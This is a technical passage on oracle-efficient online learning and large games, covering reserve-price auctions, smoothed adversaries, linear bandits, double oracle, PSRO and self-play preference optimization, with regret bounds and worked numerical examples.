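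Admissibility keeps the choice stable. If all the noise values except one column's are fixed, the best strategy among those with the same entry in that column doesn't depend on the remaining noise value, so the learner chooses among at most $\kappa$ candidates. One more round changes the gap between two candidates by at most 1, while the noise value is multiplied by at least $\delta$ in that gap. The round can therefore change the winning entry only if the noise value lies within an interval of length $1/\delta$ around a tie, which is unlikely if the noise is spread over a much wider range. When no column's entry changes, the strategy stays the same, because no two rows are alike. Adding up the chances of a switch and the cost of the noise gives a regret of at most $2k\sqrt{2T\kappa/\delta}$.

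Suppose a seller repeatedly auctions one item to ten bidders and sets a reserve price for each of them, below which that bidder can't win. If each reserve can take 100 values between 0 and 1, there are $10^{20}$ strategies. One possible matrix has a column for each bidder, which lists that bidder's reserve under each strategy. To implement it, the learner invents rounds in which one bidder bids 1 and the rest bid 0, so the revenue equals that bidder's reserve. But this matrix has $\kappa = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so the regret bound is about $2{,}800\sqrt T$.

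Dudík and colleagues instead write each reserve price in binary, with one column per digit. This takes 70 columns, but $\kappa$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 1, so the bound falls to $280\sqrt T$. The fake bids are less obvious. With three possible reserves, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the codes are 01, 10 and 11. To produce the first digit for a bidder, the learner uses fake bids of ⅓, ⅔ and 1 from that bidder, with weights 3, 2 and 4, while everyone else bids 0.

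| Reserve price | First digit | Revenue from the fake bids |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ × (3 + 2 + 4) = 3 |
| ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ × (2 + 4) = 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Raising the reserve from ⅓ to ⅔ earns 1 more, and raising it from ⅔ to 1 earns nothing more, which matches the digits. Weights of 6, 0 and 3 produce the second digit in the same way.

The bound guarantees an average regret of 0.05 after about 31 million auctions, compared with 9,200 for Hedge, which would have to store $10^{20}$ weights. The seller still has to find the best reserves for a given record. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time in the worst case, but integer-programming software is often fast in practice. An oracle whose answers are within $\varepsilon$ of the best adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. An oracle that is only within a constant factor of the best causes a more serious problem. Kalai and Vempala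 point out that the factor can enter their proof again in every round, so the general guarantee deteriorates exponentially with $T$.

The same method works for the bidder in simultaneous auctions. Given an oracle for the NP-hard offline problem, Dudík and colleagues achieve low regret against every fixed set of bids that never totals more than the bidder's value for a bundle. This answers a question that Daskalakis and Syrgkanis had left open, and it is consistent with their hardness result because the oracle solves the NP-hard problem.

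An admissible matrix always exists. Numbering the strategies and writing each number in binary gives one, as in an example from *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022). For the $10^{29}$ routes, this takes only 97 columns. The difficulty is finding opponent actions that reproduce such a matrix, and for some problems none exist. Wang and colleagues also show that an admissible matrix isn't always enough for a bound that depends on the best strategy's total loss instead of on $T$. Even a learner that rarely switches may reduce some strategy's probability from positive to zero in a single round. They give a further condition that prevents this, and the reserve-price matrix satisfies it.

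### Opponents who cannot aim precisely

Another approach is to restrict the opponent, because an unrestricted one can make the learner wrong half the time on average even when one expert makes no mistakes. For example, a learner may have to label numbers between 0 and 1 yes or no, where each expert answers yes above some threshold. The opponent keeps track of the interval of thresholds that have made no mistakes. Each round, it shows the learner the midpoint and tosses a coin for the label, which halves the interval but never empties it.

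A *smoothed* opponent can't keep this up. It can still react to the learner and choose the labels freely, but it must draw each point from a distribution whose density is at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution. If the base is uniform and $\sigma = 0.01$, each point's distribution must cover a total length of at least 0.01. After seven halvings the interval is shorter than that, so the opponent can no longer be sure of hitting it. At $\sigma = 1$ the points are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the opponent becomes unrestricted.

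The oracle in this setting takes a list of weighted, labelled points and returns the rule that fits them best. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that calls the oracle once per round. The learner draws extra points from the base distribution and gives them random Gaussian weights. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022), the fake history is a random number of randomly labelled points.

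Both methods need to know the base distribution, which is often unrealistic. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with an algorithm that also doesn't need to know $\sigma$ or $T$. Before each call to the oracle, the algorithm adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the label of every past point (1 for yes, $-1$ for no), without inventing any points. A label of 1 might become 0.4, which counts as a weak yes, or $-0.3$, a weak no. The noise reverses the sign of about one label in six.

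The scale of the noise adjusts automatically to how often two rules have disagreed. If they agree on all past points, the noise affects their scores equally. If they disagree on $n$ points, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt n$.

The table compares the regret bounds, omitting constants and logarithms of $T$. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The last column gives the factor that multiplies $\sqrt T$ when $d = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.0001$.

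| Learner | Knows the base distribution | Order of regret | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, ignoring computing time | Yes | $\sqrt{dT\ln(1/\sigma)}$ | 10 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Yes | $\sqrt{dT/\sqrt\sigma}$ | 32 |
| Block and colleagues | Yes | $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ | 316 |
| Voitovych and colleagues | No | $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ | 1,000 |

A fast algorithm can't match the bound in the first row. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any learner whose running time is below order $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ has regret of at least order $\sqrt{T\sqrt{d/\sigma}}$, so such a learner's bound must grow as a power of $1/\sigma$ rather than logarithmically. For a learner that doesn't know the base distribution, the factor of $1/\sqrt\sigma$ is unavoidable even with unlimited computation, and the bound of Voitovych and colleagues is within a factor of $\sqrt d$ of the best possible.

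Their proof compares the algorithm with a learner that runs exponential weights, with a learning rate of 1, on the same noisy labels and a finite set of rules that approximates the whole class. The two learners' average predictions on past points are close. Because the opponent's distributions are smoothed, it can't concentrate new points where the two learners differ, so their predictions are also close on new points. A learning rate of 1 would normally be far too high for a long game, but it works here because the regret of exponential weights depends on how much the experts disagree under the current weights, and the noise keeps this disagreement small on average.

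The bound improves when the points are independent draws from one unknown distribution and only the labels are adversarial. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) also put Gaussian noise on each past point. With one oracle call per round, they get regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for $N$ rules and $\sqrt{dT}$ for infinitely many, up to logarithmic factors. This resolves a problem that Lazaric and Munos posed in 2012. With an oracle, learning from such data is about as easy as ordinary statistical learning, even though the labels are adversarial.

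### Seeing only the loss of the chosen route

A driver who learns only the total delay of the route taken has to estimate the delay on each block. Exp3 estimates losses by dividing the observed loss by the probability of the choice, but follow-the-perturbed-leader picks a route without computing its probability. It can estimate the probabilities by simulation, drawing fresh noise many times and recording which routes the planner returns.

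Because estimated losses can be very large, earlier versions of the method were limited to regret of order $d\,T^{2/3}$ on general strategy sets. Wei (2026), in *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, reduces this to order $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, for any strategy set with an oracle for linear losses. The best possible order is $d\sqrt T$, and Wei's algorithm reaches it if the learner also has an ideal distribution for exploring the strategies. This distribution is easy to construct for some sets, such as rankings, but can be hard to compute in general.

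The improvement comes from changing the shape of the noise during the game. The estimates vary most in directions where the strategies in contention differ little, because the learner's choices reveal little about the losses there. The noise must be large in those directions to mask the errors, but noise that large in every direction would make the learner choose badly. Wei constructs a set of strategies with closer and closer neighbours, for which the usual stability argument fails with any fixed noise distribution. The algorithm therefore draws Gaussian noise whose variance in each direction grows with the sum of the squared estimates in that direction so far.

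Routes across the 50-by-50 grid span 2,500 dimensions, fewer than the grid's 5,100 blocks, because a route must leave every crossing it enters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older regret bound falls below the number of trips only after about 16 billion trips, and Wei's after about 310 million. Other algorithms based on exponential weights over a continuous set have smaller regret bounds and can also run with an oracle, but their computing time grows with high powers of $d$ and $T$.

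## Working with a small, growing set of strategies

A player in a zero-sum game can come close to equilibrium by mixing a small number of pure strategies, even when it has very many to choose from. A learner that knew which ones to use could run multiplicative weights on those alone. Learners don't know these strategies in advance, so several methods start with one strategy per player and add others found by a best-response oracle.

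### How short the list can be

Lipton and Young show in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that the length of the list depends only on the logarithm of the number of opponent strategies. Althöfer found the same result independently. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the opponent has $N$ pure strategies. To build the list, we draw $k$ strategies at random from the player's optimal mixed strategy, keeping repeats. The player then chooses uniformly from this list.

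Against any one strategy of the opponent, the list's loss is an average of $k$ independent numbers whose mean is at most the value of the game. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average exceeds the value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. If $k$ is larger than $\ln N/(2\varepsilon^2)$, the expected number of the opponent's $N$ strategies for which the loss is this high is less than 1. This number is always a whole number, so it must be zero for at least one possible list.

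Against an opponent who chooses among the $10^{29}$ routes of the 50-by-50 grid, a player can get within 0.05 of the game's value using a list of about 13,400 entries. Multiplicative weights needs the same number of rounds, because when the opponent runs the method and the player always makes the best reply, the replies form such a list. But to produce the list this way, the opponent has to keep a weight for every route.

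A simple game shows why the logarithm is necessary. One player picks a number from 1 to 100, the other picks any 50 of these numbers, and the first player loses 1 if its number is among the 50. The first player loses ½ on average if it chooses evenly among all 100 numbers. If it uses only 50 of them, it can lose every time, because the opponent can pick exactly those 50. The opponent has about $10^{29}$ choices, and 50 is close to half the base-2 logarithm of that number, which is 48. *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* (2013) credits Althöfer with the sampling method and with the proof that lists of logarithmic length are the best possible.

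*Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) extends the result to two-player games that aren't zero-sum. If both players have $n$ pure strategies, lists of $12 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$ entries are enough for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. The constant is larger because each player's list has to do well against the other's list, and both players must earn nearly what they earned in the original equilibrium. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the lists are shorter than the full set only when $n$ exceeds about 52,000.

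An algorithm can try every pair of lists, which takes time $n^{O(\ln n)}$. This was the first method to find approximate equilibria of such games in less than exponential time, but it is far too slow in practice. With 1,000 strategies and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each player has about $10^{323}$ possible lists. Theorists still use the result to save memory. In *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026), writing down one exact optimal strategy could take exponentially many numbers, while a near-optimal list has polynomial length.

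### Double oracle

The sampling proof doesn't show how to build the list, because it samples from the optimal strategy, which the player is still trying to find. *Double oracle* builds a list without needing that strategy. McMahan, Gordon and Blum designed it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003) for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors to watch it. The robot's pure strategies are paths, and the opponent's are sensor placements. Each player starts with one strategy, and the algorithm repeats three steps.

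1. Solve the small game in which the players can use only the strategies found so far.
2. For each player, ask an oracle for the best reply in the full game to the opponent's solution.
3. Add the new replies to the small game, or stop if there are none.

When the algorithm stops, neither player can gain by switching to a strategy outside the small game, so the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm must stop eventually, because every pass adds at least one strategy. The two replies also give a lower and an upper bound on the value of the full game, so a user can stop once the bounds are close enough.

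If rock, paper, scissors had a million extra moves, each of which lost to all three, double oracle starting from rock would add paper, then scissors, find the even mixture of the three and stop. Only the oracle would have to search the extra moves.

McMahan and colleagues timed the method against a linear program for the whole problem, on one map divided into finer and finer grids.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program (seconds) | Double oracle (seconds) | Passes |
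|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 | 10.5 | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not attempted | 41.1 | 15 |

The linear program ran short of memory on some of the finer grids, which exaggerates the gap on those grids. The robot's oracle was an ordinary shortest-path algorithm.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and co-authors in 2017, follow the same plan in games where nobody can compute an exact reply. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to do well against the opponent's current mixture, and the network joins the set as one more pure strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that researchers have applied variants to Barrage Stratego and StarCraft, and that tens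 or hundreds of passes are typically enough even when a game has too many states to list.

### Multiplicative weights on the growing set

Double oracle computes an equilibrium, so it has no way to exploit an opponent who plays rock every time in rock-paper-scissors. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a no-regret method for a player with an oracle.

1. The learner runs multiplicative weights on its current set, which starts with one strategy.
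2. After each round, it asks the oracle for the best reply in the full game to the opponent's average play since the last restart.
3. If the reply is new, the learner adds it to the set and restarts with equal weights on everything.

The proof bounds the regret between one restart and the next. During that time, the best reply to the record is already in the set, so the best strategy in the set is as good as any in the full game. With $i$ strategies and $T_i$ rounds, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T_i \ln i/2}$. The round that brings in the new reply can add up to 1 more, which the published proof omits. As with the doubling trick, the regret over the whole game is at most the sum of these bounds. If the final set has $k$ strategies, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

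$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{T\,k \ln k}{2}} .$$

If the learner doesn't know how long each period will last, the bound is up to $\sqrt2$ times as large. If both players use the method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, as with any two no-regret learners.

### What a small set saves

The new bound doesn't depend on the number of pure strategies $N$, but it isn't necessarily smaller. The bound for multiplicative weights on the full set has $\ln N$ in place of $k \ln k$, so the new bound is better only if $k^k$ is less than $N$. With a million strategies and a final set of 10, $k \ln k$ is 23 and $\ln N$ is 13.8, and over 10,000 rounds the bounds are 339 and 263. Keeping the exact sum of logarithms reduces the 339 to 275, which is still larger than 263. For the $10^{29}$ routes, the new bound is better only if the final set has at most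 21 members.

The learner keeps a table of 10 weights instead of a million, but after every round it has to call an oracle that searches all million strategies.

Dinh and colleagues compared their method with multiplicative weights, fictitious play and double oracle on 15 payoff matrices from an earlier collection. The table lists some of these games. Its last column gives $k \ln k$ on the generous assumption that the final set contains only the strategies used in the equilibrium.

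| Game | Strategies | Used in the equilibrium | $\ln N$ | $k \ln k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 880 | 1 | 6.8 | 0 |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft) | 888 | 3 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Colonel Blotto | 56 | 6 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Go on a 3 × 3 board | 1,933 | 13 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Connect Four | 1,470 | 23 | 7.3 | 72 |
| Disc game | 1,000 | 27 | 6.9 | 89 |

In seven of the 15 games, the last column is larger than $\ln N$, so the regret bound gives no reason to expect an improvement. Still, the new method came closer to equilibrium than the others in almost all 15 games, over 20 runs each. Its advantage was largest in the seven games where the equilibrium is a single pure strategy. Double oracle was at a disadvantage because the count included every multiplicative-weights step it used to solve its small games. The largest matrix has 1,933 rows, so all the games are small enough for a full table.

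In a comparison by number of oracle calls on two small poker games, the new method beat counterfactual regret minimization on Kuhn poker and nearly matched it on Leduc poker. It also won more than PSRO did from an opponent limited to 20 pure strategies.

The bound is weak when the final size $k$ is large. Dinh and colleagues describe $k$ as linearly dependent on the number of strategies in the equilibrium, but their evidence is a simulation in which $k$ levelled off as they added rows to random matrices while keeping the equilibrium's size fixed. They acknowledge that $k$ can reach $N$ in the worst case and leave bounding it as an open problem. Some games have no small set to find. In a large symmetric game with random payoffs, the equilibrium uses about half of all strategies on average. With 1,000 strategies, $k$ would be about 500, and the bound would be 21 times as large as for the full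 table.

To guard against the new method doing badly, the learner can run it alongside multiplicative weights on the full set and shift towards whichever does better. Over a run of 10,000 rounds, this adds about 1.4 to the regret bound of the new method and about 607 to that of multiplicative weights. But the learner then needs the full table again.

### Restarting without forgetting

Each restart throws away what the learner knows about its older strategies. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) avoids this by giving a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been in the set from the start. Computing that weight takes only one evaluation of the strategy against the opponent's average play, because its total loss so far is the loss from that evaluation times the number of rounds.

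The older strategies keep their weights, so the partition function jumps up when a newcomer arrives. If it rises from $W^-$ to $W^+$, the earlier regret proof goes through with an extra cost of $\ln(W^+/W^-)$. For losses between 0 and 1, a learner who starts with one strategy has regret of at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{\text{arrivals}} \ln\frac{W^+}{W^-} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

Suppose two strategies have weights 2 and 1, and a newcomer arrives with weight 3. The learner then plays the three with probabilities ⅓, ⅙ and ½, and the arrival adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the logarithmic term in the regret bound. If nine newcomers each start with half of the total probability, they add 6.2 in total, whereas restarting with equal weights at each arrival would add 15.1. With 6.2 and the best learning rate, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 177.

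That is lower than the 263 for a full table of a million strategies, but the new bound compares the learner only with strategies in its final set. Finding out how much a strategy outside the set would gain takes another call to the oracle. The bound is also small only if no newly added strategy takes nearly all of the play. Wang and colleagues support this condition with measurements but do not prove it.

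In experiments on Kuhn poker, the small game contained an exact equilibrium after about 20 oracle calls per player, compared with about 55 when the learner restarted with equal weights.

### Games that force the set to grow

Zhang and Sandholm construct games with very short descriptions in which double oracle takes exponentially many passes. In the simplest, each player picks a whole number below $n$. The player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 if the numbers differ by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick $n-1$.

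Suppose $M$ is the biggest number either player has found. Any number above $M$ beats every number up to $M$, but only the next number up earns the extra point against the top of the opponent's mixture. The best reply is therefore never more than $M+1$, so each pass raises $M$ by at most one. From a random start, double oracle needs about $n/3$ passes on average.

The players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. The game then has to track only who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one. With $d$ digits, the number of states is proportional to $d$, although each player has $n = 2^d$ numbers to choose from. For 30 digits, double oracle needs about 360 million passes. Multiplicative weights against best replies would come within 5% of the payoff range after about 4,200 rounds, but it would have to maintain about a billion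 weights.

The same reasoning covers any method that adds only best replies to mixtures of strategies already found, since such a reply can never skip a number. Online Double Oracle and its virtual version both work this way, so their final sets would also contain hundreds of millions of strategies, even though the game's equilibrium uses only one. The number of strategies in the equilibrium therefore can't bound $k$ in general.

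Zhang and Sandholm give a weaker example for game trees. It has on the order of $d$ states, and double oracle needs at least $2^{d-1}$ passes to solve it, but only with the worst possible starting strategies and the worst choice whenever equilibria or replies are tied. The example no longer works if double oracle ignores replies that bring no improvement.

Two variants, sequence-form double oracle and extensive-form double oracle (XDO), are guaranteed to finish in a number of passes polynomial in the size of the tree. XDO adds single actions to the small game instead of whole plans. But *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) points out that a single pass can take very long. XDO shrinks the permitted error exponentially from pass to pass, so its total work can be exponential in the number of decision points. If the error halves at each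 pass and the work grows as one over the error squared, the thirtieth pass takes about $10^{17}$ times as long as the first. Tang and colleagues' Periodic Double Oracle needs only polynomial work. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) presents Adaptive Double Oracle, whose work is polynomial in the size of the final small game.

PSRO has the same weakness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study rules that choose the mixture to reply to using only payoffs inside the small game. For any such rule and any $N$, there is an $N$-by-$N$ game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add every strategy. This can happen even when the equilibrium uses few strategies. On the same games, a rule with access to the full payoff matrix would need at most two more passes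 than the number of strategies in the equilibrium.

The full payoff matrix of a large game is unavailable, so Global PSRO works from estimates. It trains replies to several different mixtures of strategies. For each reply, it estimates how well an opponent who can use any strategy could do against the best mixture of the current set plus that reply. It then adds the reply with the lowest estimate. Global PSRO beat earlier versions of PSRO in experiments, but its convergence theorem assumes exact best replies.

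### When neural networks stand in for the exact steps

Reinforcement learning rarely finds an exact best reply. Dinh and colleagues show that if every reply is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in the long run. But measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the best reply, which training doesn't supply. In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), one of the two oracles is approximate, so double oracle ends in only an approximate equilibrium of the estimated game.

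Wang and colleagues tested how much such errors matter, using two flawed oracles. One replaced each action of the best reply with a random one 10% of the time. The other computed an exact reply to a sample of 10 opponents instead of the full mixture. With either oracle, their method did worse than plain restarts on Leduc poker and on a small version of the card game Goofspiel, probably because it kept too much weight on early, flawed replies. Shrinking the influence of the past by a factor of 50 fixed this, but they chose that factor after seeing the results. Their theorems assume exact payoffs, not noisy estimates.

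A network can also replace the table of weights. In self-play preference optimization, which Wu and co-authors introduced in 2024 for training language models, the pure strategies are all the possible answers to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (word pieces), there are about $10^{2250}$ possible answers of 500 tokens. The network assigns a probability to every answer without listing them. A multiplicative step should multiply each probability by $e^{\eta\,\cdot\,\text{win rate}}$ and then divide by the partition function. The win rate is the chance that a judge prefers the answer to one from the current model.

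The training approximates this step by drawing a few answers to each prompt, estimating their win rates with a separate preference model, and adjusting the network until the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one is close to $\eta$ times the win rate, minus $\eta/2$. The $\eta/2$ approximates the logarithm of the partition function. A model wins half the time against itself, so by Hoeffding's lemma the true value is between $\eta/2$ and $\eta/2 + \eta^2/8$, a narrow range if $\eta$ is small.

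The regret proof no longer applies directly, because it needs the exact multiplier for every strategy in every round. If the logarithm of a multiplier is off by up to $\delta$, the learner behaves as though the losses were off by up to $\delta/\eta$, which can add $2\delta/\eta$ to its average regret. With a million strategies, 10,000 rounds and the best learning rate, 0.105, a 1% error in each multiplier can add 0.19 per round, while the bound for exact updates is 0.026. Errors that cancel out over time do less harm, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will.

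The proof also relies on the best strategy's final weight being at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$. But an answer the model never draws gets no direct update, so its weight depends on how the network generalizes from other answers. If the preference model has a consistent bias, the learner can have low regret on the estimated win rates while choosing answers that people like less.

The number of rounds is also a problem. With $10^{2250}$ equally weighted answers, an average regret of 0.05 takes about a million rounds. Starting from a trained model that already gave each of the 500 tokens of a good answer a probability of ½ would reduce this to about 69,000. Wu and co-authors trained for three rounds and used the final network, but the equilibrium theorem covers only the average over all rounds.
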